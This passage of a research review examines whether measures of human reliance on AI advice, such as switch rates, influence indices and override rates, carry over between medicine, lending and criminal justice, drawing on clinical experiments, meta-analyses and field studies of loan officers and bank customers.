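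The best evidence that patterns carry over comes from Green and Chen's 2019 study, which used similar participants and nearly identical tasks in the two settings it compared. A hospital and a bank differ in far more ways than those settings did, so patterns will probably carry over less well between them. If results differ between two domains, the domain may not be the reason. To find out, researchers would also need to know how much results vary between tasks, interfaces and groups of people within a single domain.

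## How much reliance varies within a single domain

Medicine, lending and criminal justice each cover many different tasks. If two groups of doctors differ as much in their use of AI as doctors and loan officers do, the field is a poor predictor of whether a reliance score will carry over. Medicine is a good field for checking this because researchers have run nearly the same experiment in several specialties.

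### Four specialties, one protocol

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians who worked under the two-stage protocol on real past cases. Radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, a mixed group of medical professionals classified ECGs, and endoscopy specialists and trainees judged short videos of the gut. The stated totals are 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, but the counts for the separate studies add up to 314 clinicians and about 14,000 cases, 12,000 of them from endoscopy.

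*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) reports on six diagnostic settings, but these are the same studies that Campagner and colleagues report, with endoscopy split into three tasks. The numbers of clinicians and cases match, and so do the results once they are put on the same scale. Campagner and colleagues give switches to the AI's answer as a share of all cases, while *Calibrating Reliance* gives them as a share of disagreements. Converted to a share of disagreements, Campagner and colleagues' figures are about 45% for X-rays and 32% for ECGs, and *Calibrating Reliance* reports 44% and 32%. The two papers therefore count as one body of evidence.

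| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 7 | 21 | 274 |
| Cases per clinician | 120 | 12 | 20 | Up to 90 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Switches to the AI's answer, as a share of disagreements | 13% | 44% | 32% | 26% to 30% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |

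The influence index measures how far the AI's advice moved clinicians towards its answers. Campagner and colleagues calculate the agreement between clinician and AI before and after the advice, correct both figures for chance agreement, and subtract one from the other. The index does not account for whether the advice was right, so a high value does not mean that patients would benefit. The odds ratio for detrimental algorithmic aversion, also called self-anchoring bias, is above 1 when clinicians kept wrong answers more often than they accepted corrections.

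Final agreement was similar in all four specialties, but the other measures varied widely. When they disagreed with the AI, the orthopaedists were more than three times as likely as the radiologists to take its answer. If a bank's loan officers took the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, that rate would fall in the middle of the medical range and would not show whether bankers and doctors treat AI differently. The experiments that ran one design in several domains did not report this rate for both medicine and lending, so the two fields cannot be compared directly.

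The influence index of the AI's advice varied as much within one specialty as across all four. On the ECGs, it was 0.41 among novices and 0.13 among experts. Novices had more mistakes to correct, but the published rates imply that they were also more likely to take the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, doing so in about 58% of disagreements, compared with about 18% for experts.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The ECG clinicians answered again after seeing the AI's advice, and a last time after seeing an explanation. The ECG figures in the table appear to average the changes after the advice with the much rarer changes after the explanation. Campagner and colleagues take the rarer changes as a sign that explanations made clinicians more resistant, but clinicians who had already accepted the advice had little left to change.

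In endoscopy, by contrast, reliance varied little between tasks. Clinicians switched in 30% of disagreements when spotting lesions likely to bleed, 26% when spotting inflammation and 27% when grading ulcerative colitis. Trainees and specialists also differed little, with influence indices of 0.18 and 0.13. All three tasks used short videos and an AI that was right 80% of the time, so scores may carry over well between tasks this similar.

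Some of the spread between specialties is probably noise. Only seven orthopaedists took part, and each read 12 X-rays. The influence index of 0.00 for MRI is hard to reconcile with the positive values for every subgroup of radiologists. The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. For ECG novices who saw only the advice, the interval for agreement runs from 82% to 83%. That precision would require thousands of independent answers, and the whole ECG study included 420 readings. Campagner and colleagues warn against generalising from the results, partly because they did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

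### One formula, two scores

Both papers also report "appropriate reliance", a single score meant to sum up how well people use advice. It is the share of all cases in which the clinician responded well, whether by accepting a correction, keeping a right answer against wrong advice, or finding the right answer when she and the AI had both been wrong. It also counts cases in which her answer stayed the same but her confidence rose when she and the AI were both right, or fell when both were wrong.

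| Appropriate reliance | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campagner and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Cabitza and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.26 to 0.35 |

Both papers use the same formula, but ECG reading has the best score in one and the worst in the other. Cabitza and colleagues propose grades for the score that rate 0.17 as "insufficient" and 0.52 as "very good".

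Missing data on confidence may explain the gap between 0.17 and 0.52. Neither paper reports confidence results for the ECG study, so the researchers probably had no record of whether confidence rose or fell. Clinicians and AI agreed from the start in about 69% of ECG cases, and counting half of those as good responses would add 0.35 to the score, which matches the gap. Neither paper describes doing this, although Campagner and colleagues assume a 50% chance of a rise in confidence when they calculate what luck alone would produce.

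Whatever the cause, the choice of method changed the ECG score by more than the specialties differ in either paper. It also affects "appropriate influence", which Campagner and colleagues calculate by rescaling appropriate reliance so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. ECG reading has the only positive value, at 0.04, compared with −0.05 for endoscopy, −0.22 for X-rays and −0.59 for MRI, but its lead depends on the appropriate reliance score of 0.52.

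### Expertise

The gap between ECG novices and experts suggests that skilled people are harder to sway, and other studies partly support this. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, summarizes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, ranging from lay people to primary care physicians, used an AI tool for skin conditions. A persuasive explanation made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. This effect was much weaker among people with clinical training, but it did not disappear.

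Experts may also appear to rely less because they have fewer errors to correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays. The radiologists were already right in most cases, so advice could improve few of their answers.

Experts can also misuse good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* covers the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong diagnosis after correct advice, while experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.042). The AI-harm rate would count the abandoned diagnoses as harm even though the AI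 was right.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients, sometimes with an AI's suggestion. The suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but the study found no correlation between the size of that influence and clinical experience. All of the doctors already worked in intensive care, so the study compared more and less experienced doctors within one specialty rather than experts with outsiders.

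A label such as "expert" therefore does not predict reliance by itself. Reliance may depend more on whether the person has knowledge relevant to the case that the AI lacks. A cardiologist who recognises a pattern on an ECG has a reason to reject wrong advice, while a physician who knows nothing about a disease has only the AI's advice to go on. These studies fit that explanation but did not test it.

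### Difficulty and complexity

People have more reason to follow an AI when a task is hard for them and the AI is better at it. This could explain the difference between ECGs and MRI. Working alone, the clinicians were right on 56% of ECGs and the AI on 70%, while the radiologists reading MRI scans were about as accurate as their AI (79% and 80%). But it does not explain the X-rays, where the orthopaedists switched more than anyone else even though the AI was less accurate than the average orthopaedist. The orthopaedists' accuracy rose by about nine percentage points, or roughly eight more right answers in 84 readings.

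Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, propose comparing tasks from different fields by their complexity. They reviewed 127 papers on human-AI decisions and counted three things for each task: the pieces of information a person has to process, the steps they have to take, and the changes in either during the task. Very few of the researchers had considered complexity when designing their tasks. One paper found that people and AI together did worse as the number of features grew, and another found that people shown more features struggled to spot the AI's errors. A third found no effect on performance.

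Tasks in the same domain can differ widely in how much information they give participants and how many steps they involve. Among the example tasks that Salimzadeh and colleagues list, four studies of reoffending gave participants between eight and 11 pieces of information. A fifth, which also asked about loan defaults and plotted how variables were related, gave them 132. The number of steps ranged from 10 to 200. Yet two tasks from different domains, one about the clinical care of children and one about the nutrients in food, had the same amount of information, although only the first required specialist knowledge and carried high stakes.

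Salimzadeh and colleagues' scale describes an experiment better than it predicts reliance. Each case counts as a separate step, so a study with 200 cases looks more complex than one with 10, even if every case is easy. They also treat a plot, a table and an image as equally demanding to read, because they had no basis for ranking them. An ECG and an MRI scan could therefore receive the same count, even though clinicians' accuracy in reading them differs widely.

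### Diagnosis and forecast

It may be more useful to distinguish judgments about present facts, such as whether a bone is broken, from predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. This distinction affects what a reliance score means even when everyone acts sensibly.

Some loans default even though they were reasonable risks. If an AI recommends approving them and an officer agrees, researchers who count the defaults as wrong advice will give the officer an accept-on-wrong rate of 100%, although nobody could have chosen better. A radiologist who accepted every wrong reading of a scan would have the same rate, but the scans might have contained enough evidence to catch the mistakes.

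A single field can involve both judgments about present facts and forecasts. An oncologist diagnoses a tumour and then forecasts how long the patient will live. A bank officer checks whether an income statement is genuine and then forecasts repayment. A score for diagnosing tumours may therefore have more in common with one for detecting false income statements than with one for predicting survival.

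### Stakes, incentives and time pressure

Experiments provide little evidence about stakes because researchers rarely vary them, and 67.7% of the studies that Salimzadeh and colleagues reviewed did not specify how risky the task was. Some studies create high stakes with a story. In one, participants approved or rejected requests to install software and were told either that a hacker was targeting the company or that good work would earn them a party invitation. Medical experiments have a similar limit, since the physicians who read chest X-rays knew that their answers would not affect a real patient.

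In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues (2026) found that incentives made people follow wrong advice less often. Incentives also differ within each field, which complicates comparisons between fields. One bank may pay its officers for every loan they approve, while another cuts their bonus when a borrower defaults. If officers at the two banks accepted wrong advice at different rates, the pay scheme could be the cause, even with the same software and equally skilled staff. A lower rate could also reflect suspicion of all advice rather than better judgement.

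Time pressure also varies within a single hospital, between an emergency department at night and a scheduled reading session. The four medical studies offer little evidence on it, because the clinicians answered online questionnaires. In endoscopy, clinicians watched each video first without the AI and then again with its markings, which gave them extra time to look. Some may therefore have changed their minds because of the second viewing rather than the AI.

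### Whether doctors learn from outcomes

Feedback could correct bad reliance if people used it to find out when an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug was equally effective or equally ineffective in both groups. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

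| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

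In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and rated it as more effective for those patients. In the second, they also judged a useless drug to be considerably effective. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so being a physician does not seem to protect against this error.

In Experiment 1, the physicians treated so many "high sensitivity" patients that the average physician saw only about three untreated ones, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. This resembles the selective labels problem in lending. For "low sensitivity" patients, where they saw about 13 untreated cases, their average rating was almost exactly right. But scarce evidence cannot explain the result of Experiment 2, where they saw about 19 untreated "low sensitivity" patients, most of whom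 recovered, and still rated the drug at 47.

Some physicians may have understood the question differently. In both experiments, the ratings for "high sensitivity" patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician who took "effective" to mean "most treated patients got better" would give that answer whether or not the drug had helped. This would explain the high ratings in Experiment 2, but not the gap between the two labels.

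The physicians saw the AI's label from the start, so the results cannot be used to calculate RAIR, RSR or an AI-harm rate. No group worked without labels or with labels from a human. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease, and advise caution in applying the results to real practice.

The kind of feedback probably matters more than the field. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* learned the correct diagnosis after every case, so they could see at once when the AI had been wrong. The physicians treating the invented disease had to compare recovery rates across four groups of patients to discover that the AI had been wrong. A loan officer's feedback is more like these physicians', but it arrives years later.

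### Whether overreliance is a personal trait

Reliance might also depend on the person more than on the task. If some people follow wrong advice in every task, an employer could test staff once and expect the result to hold for other work. Swaroop and colleagues found that people's overreliance was stable within one session of one task. A personal trait would produce that stability, but so could other things that stay the same within a session, such as the person's skill at the task, the AI, the interface and often the person's strategy.

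Skill alone can make a person's accept-on-wrong score stable. People who are more accurate on their own tend to have lower scores, even if they switch to the AI's answer just as often when they disagree with it. The gap between a more skilled and a less skilled person will therefore reappear in every large batch of cases, even though neither is more easily led. On a second task where the less skilled person is the more skilled one, that person will have the lower score.

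Questionnaires have not identified people who are prone to overreliance either. Attitudes to AI did not predict how far the intensive-care doctors followed its dose suggestions. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of the labels predicted how often physicians gave the drug. These results weaken the case that overreliance is a trait people can report, but people could still have a habit of deferring that they are unaware of.

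Researchers have to follow the same people across several tasks to separate a trait from skill. The experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues, and Srinivasan and Thomason covered more than one domain, but each participant worked in only one. In the endoscopy data, 274 clinicians made 12,000 assessments, about 44 each. No single task had more than 30 videos, so at least some clinicians must have done two or three tasks. Their records could show whether the clinicians who most often followed wrong advice about bleeding also did so when grading colitis, but both papers report only group averages.

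## What reviews and meta-analyses can show

No single experiment covers more than a few tasks, so researchers compare results across many published studies. A systematic review uses fixed rules to collect the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their numerical results. Both can show that results differ between settings, but not whether a measure meant the same thing in each. For example, a physician might accept wrong advice because they believe it, and a loan officer because they feel obliged to follow it. Published scores rarely include people's reasons, so a meta-analyst may see two identical results.

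Studies often measure performance on different scales, so meta-analysts convert the results into the same unit. A common choice is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Converting results to a standardized effect size such as *g* does not make them equivalent. Suppose an AI raises average accuracy from 70% to 75% in two experiments, and participants' underlying skill has a standard deviation of five points in both. If each participant judges 500 cases, *g* is about 0.9. If each judges only 15, chance adds more variation to the scores and *g* falls to about 0.4. A domain where cases are cheap to collect could therefore appear to benefit more from AI.

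### People and AI together

The best-known meta-analysis in this field is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Its 370 effect sizes come from 106 experiments in 74 papers, selected from 5,126.

"Augmentation" means that people and AI together do better than people alone, and "synergy" means that the combination does better than whichever of the two was better alone. The person in the invented domain A did better with the AI than alone but worse than the AI, so she had augmentation without synergy. The experiments showed the same pattern on average. In the table, a positive value means the combination did better.

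| Experiments | Effect sizes | Augmentation (*g*) | Synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Choosing an option or giving a number | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Tasks with images | 164 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Tasks with numbers | 24 | 0.84 | −1.08 |

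Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, as they do in diagnosis, lending and bail. The gain on creative tasks was not significantly different from zero, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks.

The effect of AI advice also depended on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the AI's advice still improved their performance. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would have done worse with it, so the participants must have been better than chance at choosing which advice to follow.

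Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which is more than the 73% to 81% they would have scored by choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's.

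Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, even RAIR and RSR partly measure task skill, and a group's scores could change when it moves to a less familiar task.

The last two rows of the table show how much the choice of comparison matters. The AI helped people equally with images and with numbers. But with numbers the combination did far worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, while with images it roughly matched it. The image tasks include birds and satellite pictures, so these rows do not amount to a comparison of radiology and lending. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test field of application as a moderator (a factor that might explain why results differ). Their analysis therefore cannot compare medicine, lending and justice. It also pooled performance, so it provides no direct evidence about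 measures of reliance.

### What to expect in a new setting

Results differ between studies partly by chance, because each study tests a limited number of people. Heterogeneity is the variation that is not due to chance, and the statistic *I*² gives it as a share of the total variation between results. *I*² was 97.7% for synergy and 93.8% for augmentation, so very little of the variation was due to chance.

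But *I*² does not show how far apart the results are. If every study were very large, chance would explain almost none of the variation, and even trivial differences would produce an *I*² near 100%. A prediction interval is more useful because it estimates the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, and shrinks as studies accumulate even if their results remain far apart.

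Vaccaro and colleagues do not give prediction intervals, but their figures are enough to calculate them. A 95% interval is approximately

average ± 2 × √(τ² + *SE*²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects and *SE* is the standard error of the average. The calculation assumes that true effects follow a bell curve.

| | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.53 to 0.74 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
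| τ² | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new setting | −0.6 to 1.9 | −2.4 to 1.9 |

The average for augmentation is clearly positive, but these figures suggest that AI advice would make people perform worse in about one new setting in six. They also suggest that people and AI together would outperform either the person or the AI alone in about four settings in ten, even though the average for synergy is clearly negative. That is close to the share observed in the experiments, where 140 of 315 effect sizes (44%) for decision tasks scored by accuracy showed synergy.

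For a bank that wants to use findings from hospitals, the interval matters more than the average because the bank is a new setting. Even the interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the bank resembled the settings already studied. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and participants in experiments may not represent real workplaces.

Knowing whether the AI or people perform better alone does not help the bank much. The same calculation gives an interval for augmentation of −0.4 to 1.8 when the AI is better and −1.0 to 1.8 when people are better. For augmentation, 50.2% of all variation was between experiments and 43.6% was between results from the same experiment, which could differ in the treatment or the performance measure. Two results can therefore differ widely without any change of domain.

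### The same question with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The new analysis has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. Average augmentation was 0.53 (*I*² = 92.9%) and average synergy was −0.35 (*I*² = 93.8%). The averages therefore followed the same pattern for a different kind of AI, and the results again varied widely.

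The factors associated with better results were less consistent between the two analyses. In the 2024 analysis, neither AI explanations nor the use of crowd workers, such as those on Mechanical Turk, made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from an AI that gave explanations, and crowd workers gained less than others. The 2024 analysis also showed a hint of progress, as average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023. The 2026 analysis's average of −0.35 does not continue that rise.

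Vaccaro and colleagues call their 2026 results on such factors exploratory. Study features tend to occur together, and the team did not correct for the number of comparisons. A chatbot's explanation may also have little in common with the highlighted words or charts in older experiments. The software recorded each task's domain, but the team does not name domain among the factors related to the results.

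Both analyses may overstate how much AI helps people, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This pattern can arise when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. The newer analysis also has little evidence on synergy, because only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. For most of the others, nobody can tell whether the AI would have done better without the person.

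### Which reliance measures researchers have tested

Raees and Papangelis reviewed measures of reliance instead of performance. Their searches of two databases returned 729 results, from which they kept 22 studies. These were peer-reviewed experiments that gave people AI advice on decisions and measured appropriate reliance from their behaviour.

| Measure | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
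| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 (but only 7 in the list of studies) |

All but one of the studies used overreliance or RAIR, but only two used both, one with photographs of birds and the other with drug prescriptions and logic puzzles. The studies therefore offer little evidence on whether the two measures lead to the same conclusions. RAIR has also had few independent tests. Ujwal Gadiraju or Niklas Kühl co-wrote eight of the ten studies that used it, and Kühl helped introduce the measure.

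Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in education, seven in business or work, and five in leisure, sport or the arts. These categories mix different tasks. The business category includes guessing a stranger's income or occupation. Other participants solved mazes or planned trips. Two studies used loan applications, two used drug prescriptions and one used predictions of reoffending, but all five recruited crowd workers.

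Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices. Of the other two, one asked a general sample to classify leaves, and the other, a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues, tested professionals on medical diagnosis. That study reported RAIR and RSR but not overreliance, so none of the 13 studies of overreliance tested people on decisions from their own profession.

The sample contains only one medical study, so it cannot show how much RAIR varies between groups of clinicians, or whether clinicians with a high RAIR also have low overreliance. It contains no finance professionals. The loan studies show how crowd workers respond to advice about borrowers, but not whether trained loan officers would respond the same way when their employer records their overrides.

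The wider literature has smaller gaps than this sample. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and their search terms could miss medical papers that describe the same behaviour in other words. For example, researchers have tested hundreds of clinicians under the two-stage protocol, and the European Commission's experiment included bankers. However, that experiment's measure of reliance does not show whether the AI corrected the bankers' mistakes or caused new ones.

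Raees and Papangelis conclude that there is little research on whether measures of appropriate reliance are valid across domains. They suggest giving similar people different tasks and checking whether the measures produce similar results. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 11 acknowledged the limits of testing lay people on tasks outside their expertise.

### Aversion to AI and automation bias

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 compare settings, but they pooled measures of how people responded to AI, not of whether they followed right or wrong advice. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered subjects including medical diagnosis, job interviews, restaurants and self-driving cars.

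Qin and colleagues sorted the decisions by whether people see AI as more capable than humans and whether they think the decision needs to be tailored to the individual. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable and thought tailoring was unnecessary (an effect of 0.27, in a unit similar to *g*). Otherwise they preferred humans (−0.50). In its announcement of the study, MIT Sloan (2025) said people readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends, and contrasted this with medical diagnosis.

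*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a slight aversion to AI on average (−0.21). The aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It weakened over time and was weaker in more realistic studies.

In both analyses, people's attitude to AI depends on the setting, and they seem less reluctant about it in business or finance than in some other fields. Zehnle and colleagues explain this by comparing whole domains, while Qin and colleagues use perceptions that can vary within a domain. For example, forecasting a share price and advising a family on its pension are both finance, but people may want only the pension advice to take account of their circumstances.

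Perceptions of capability and tailoring still leave a lot unexplained. In the supplement to their paper, Qin and colleagues give 80% prediction intervals for each of the four combinations of the two. After they removed outliers, the interval for the combination most favourable to AI ran from −0.14 to 0.67, so people in a new setting like this might still prefer a human. Preferences are also a poor substitute for measures of reliance, because Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did.

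Research on automation bias comes closer to measuring harm, but its results are hard to transfer between domains. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis of clinical studies in which wrong advice made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. A relative increase like this depends on how often people are wrong without advice. In domain A, the invented person is wrong in 30% of cases when she works alone and in 58% when she gets wrong advice, a relative increase of 93%. In domain B, the same habit raises her error rate from 10% to 46%, a relative increase of 360%.

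*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that who takes part may matter as much as the domain. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

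Such a count ignores the size of each study, and a small study can easily miss a real bias. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked participants for forecasts, which are harder than judgements about present facts. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution when comparing domains by pooling published results. If the evidence on criminal justice comes from crowd workers and the evidence on medicine from clinicians, an apparent difference between the two fields may be due only to who took part in the experiments.

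## Evidence from field trials and deployed systems

Field studies involve people making decisions in their own jobs, so they avoid the problem of using crowd workers in place of loan officers or judges. But most workplaces don't record what people would have decided without the AI, so researchers usually cannot calculate RAIR, RSR or the AI-harm rate.

### Override rates

The usual substitute is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the user rejects. If the user can only accept or reject, the override rate equals one minus the agreement rate. Neither rate shows whether the decision was right.

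Suppose officers at three banks each reject 30% of the AI's recommendations, so the three override logs look the same. At the first bank, the model gives bad advice and the officers are catching its mistakes, so the bank should fix the model. At the second, the model makes good use of the file, but the officers learn things in interviews that the file does not contain, so the bank should leave them alone. At the third, the model is good but the officers dislike taking advice from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion, so the bank should persuade them to accept more of the recommendations.

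The override rate also depends on which cases reach a person. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) used round tables and interviews with experts to study how people and software share decisions on consumer credit. They added the handling of special cases to a list of nine roles that a human can have in an automated process, such as correcting the system's recommendations. Suppose a lender's software decides 9,500 of 10,000 applications alone and sends the 500 unusual ones to officers, who reject its recommendation in 200. The override rate is 40% for the cases officers saw and 2% for all applications. Neither figure is comparable with the rate at a hospital where doctors see the AI's advice on every patient.

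A very low override rate is also ambiguous, because the officers may check every file and find the advice sound, or they may approve whatever the software recommends. Züger and colleagues discuss a European Court of Justice ruling on the German credit bureau Schufa, under which a decision still counts as automated if the person "draws strongly" on the software's output. A regulator could not tell from the override rate alone whether a bank's human review was genuine.

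Evaluating decisions from a log, even a complete one, requires a definition of a good decision. According to Züger and colleagues, a good credit decision for a lender is at least profitable, lawful and unlikely to end in default, and other standards such as non-discrimination may also apply. An officer who overrides a profitable recommendation because it discriminates would look mistaken in a log that recorded only repayment.

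### Loan officers who overrule the AI

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually detailed records from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Software made all the company's lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, when the company brought loan officers back. The AI now recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

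Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9% of them, so about 11,260 of the approvals were overrides. The override rate for all applications cannot be calculated, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about applicants it turns down. If the officers and the AI had both rejected another 20,000 applicants, for example, the officers would have overruled the AI in 29% of all decisions.

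The missing applications also make accept-on-wrong meaningless here. In a sample of approved loans, the officers have by definition followed every recommendation to approve and overruled every recommendation to reject, however good their judgement. Creditworthy applicants whom both the AI and the officer rejected may be victims of overreliance, but the company has no record of them. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications do not affect their results, because an officer who agrees with the AI adds nothing to its advice, which is reasonable for their purpose.

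Chen and colleagues instead measured profit, comparing what the company earned on each loan with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' decisions brought in 13,153 yuan per loan on average, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan for the AI. However, the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

For loans that the AI recommended rejecting, the estimate assumes that the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at its average interest rate, and that they would have repaid just as reliably. It therefore cannot show whether the AI was right to recommend rejection. The officers also approved larger loans than the AI recommended (161,846 yuan on average, against 126,947), at lower interest rates and for longer terms. Very few borrowers failed to repay the principal in the year studied, so larger loans usually earned more, which may explain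 some of the officers' advantage.

The records are more useful for distinguishing between the possible reasons for overruling an AI. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of each reason and tested whether officers added more or less profit when the sign was present. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the difference as a share of the standard deviation of the officers' contribution to profit.

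| Sign in the records | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +7.5% |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +7.1% |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −16.2% |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −11.4% |
| Borrower also had loans from other institutions | 38.3% | −23.8% |
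| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −7.8% |
| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −3.8% |

The officers' notes on family support and lawsuits are good evidence of private knowledge, since this information came from the interview. The results for shared origins and pressure to approve loans suggest that overrides also occur because the officer's interests differ from the company's.

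The evidence for aversion is weaker, although one officer told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". Chen and colleagues treat loans from other institutions as a sign of aversion because the AI should handle such complicated cases better, so officers ought to defer to it more. But the results show only that officers add less value in these cases, which could happen for other reasons. An officer may also ask for a document because something in the application looks wrong. All of the differences are small compared with the variation between loans.

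The effects changed when the company began, in July 2024, to evaluate its officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their recent loans. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains in profit, and shared origins with smaller losses, but the two signs of aversion were associated with larger losses. The company also separated its lending and sales departments at about that time, so the new evaluation may not be the only cause. Still, if the value of an override can change this much within one company in a year, an override rate from one bank is a poor guide to other banks and an even poorer guide to hospitals.

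### Advice from an AI and from a banker who uses one

In an experiment reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) first asked 27 bankers at a large German savings bank to judge ten past personal loans each, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk. The experiment therefore recorded the bankers' initial decisions, which the Chinese lender did not have. Their final recommendations on whether to invest matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were about as accurate as the AI's.

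The researchers then recruited 137 customers at two branches and gave each €100 per loan, which they could invest in the loan or keep. The customers made decisions on ten loans, received advice and decided again. The researchers told them, at random, that the advice came from an AI, a banker who had worked with an AI, or a banker, with no mention of the AI.

Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to end up following the advice when it came from a banker with an AI than when it came from the AI alone. The two sources disagreed about some loans, but on the four where their advice was identical, customers still followed the banker with the AI 79.2% of the time and the AI alone 68.3% of the time. Hiding the AI's part in the banker's advice made no significant difference. Agreement therefore depended on who seemed to be giving the advice, so a bank could raise its agreement rate by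 putting a banker's name on its software's recommendations, without improving the software.

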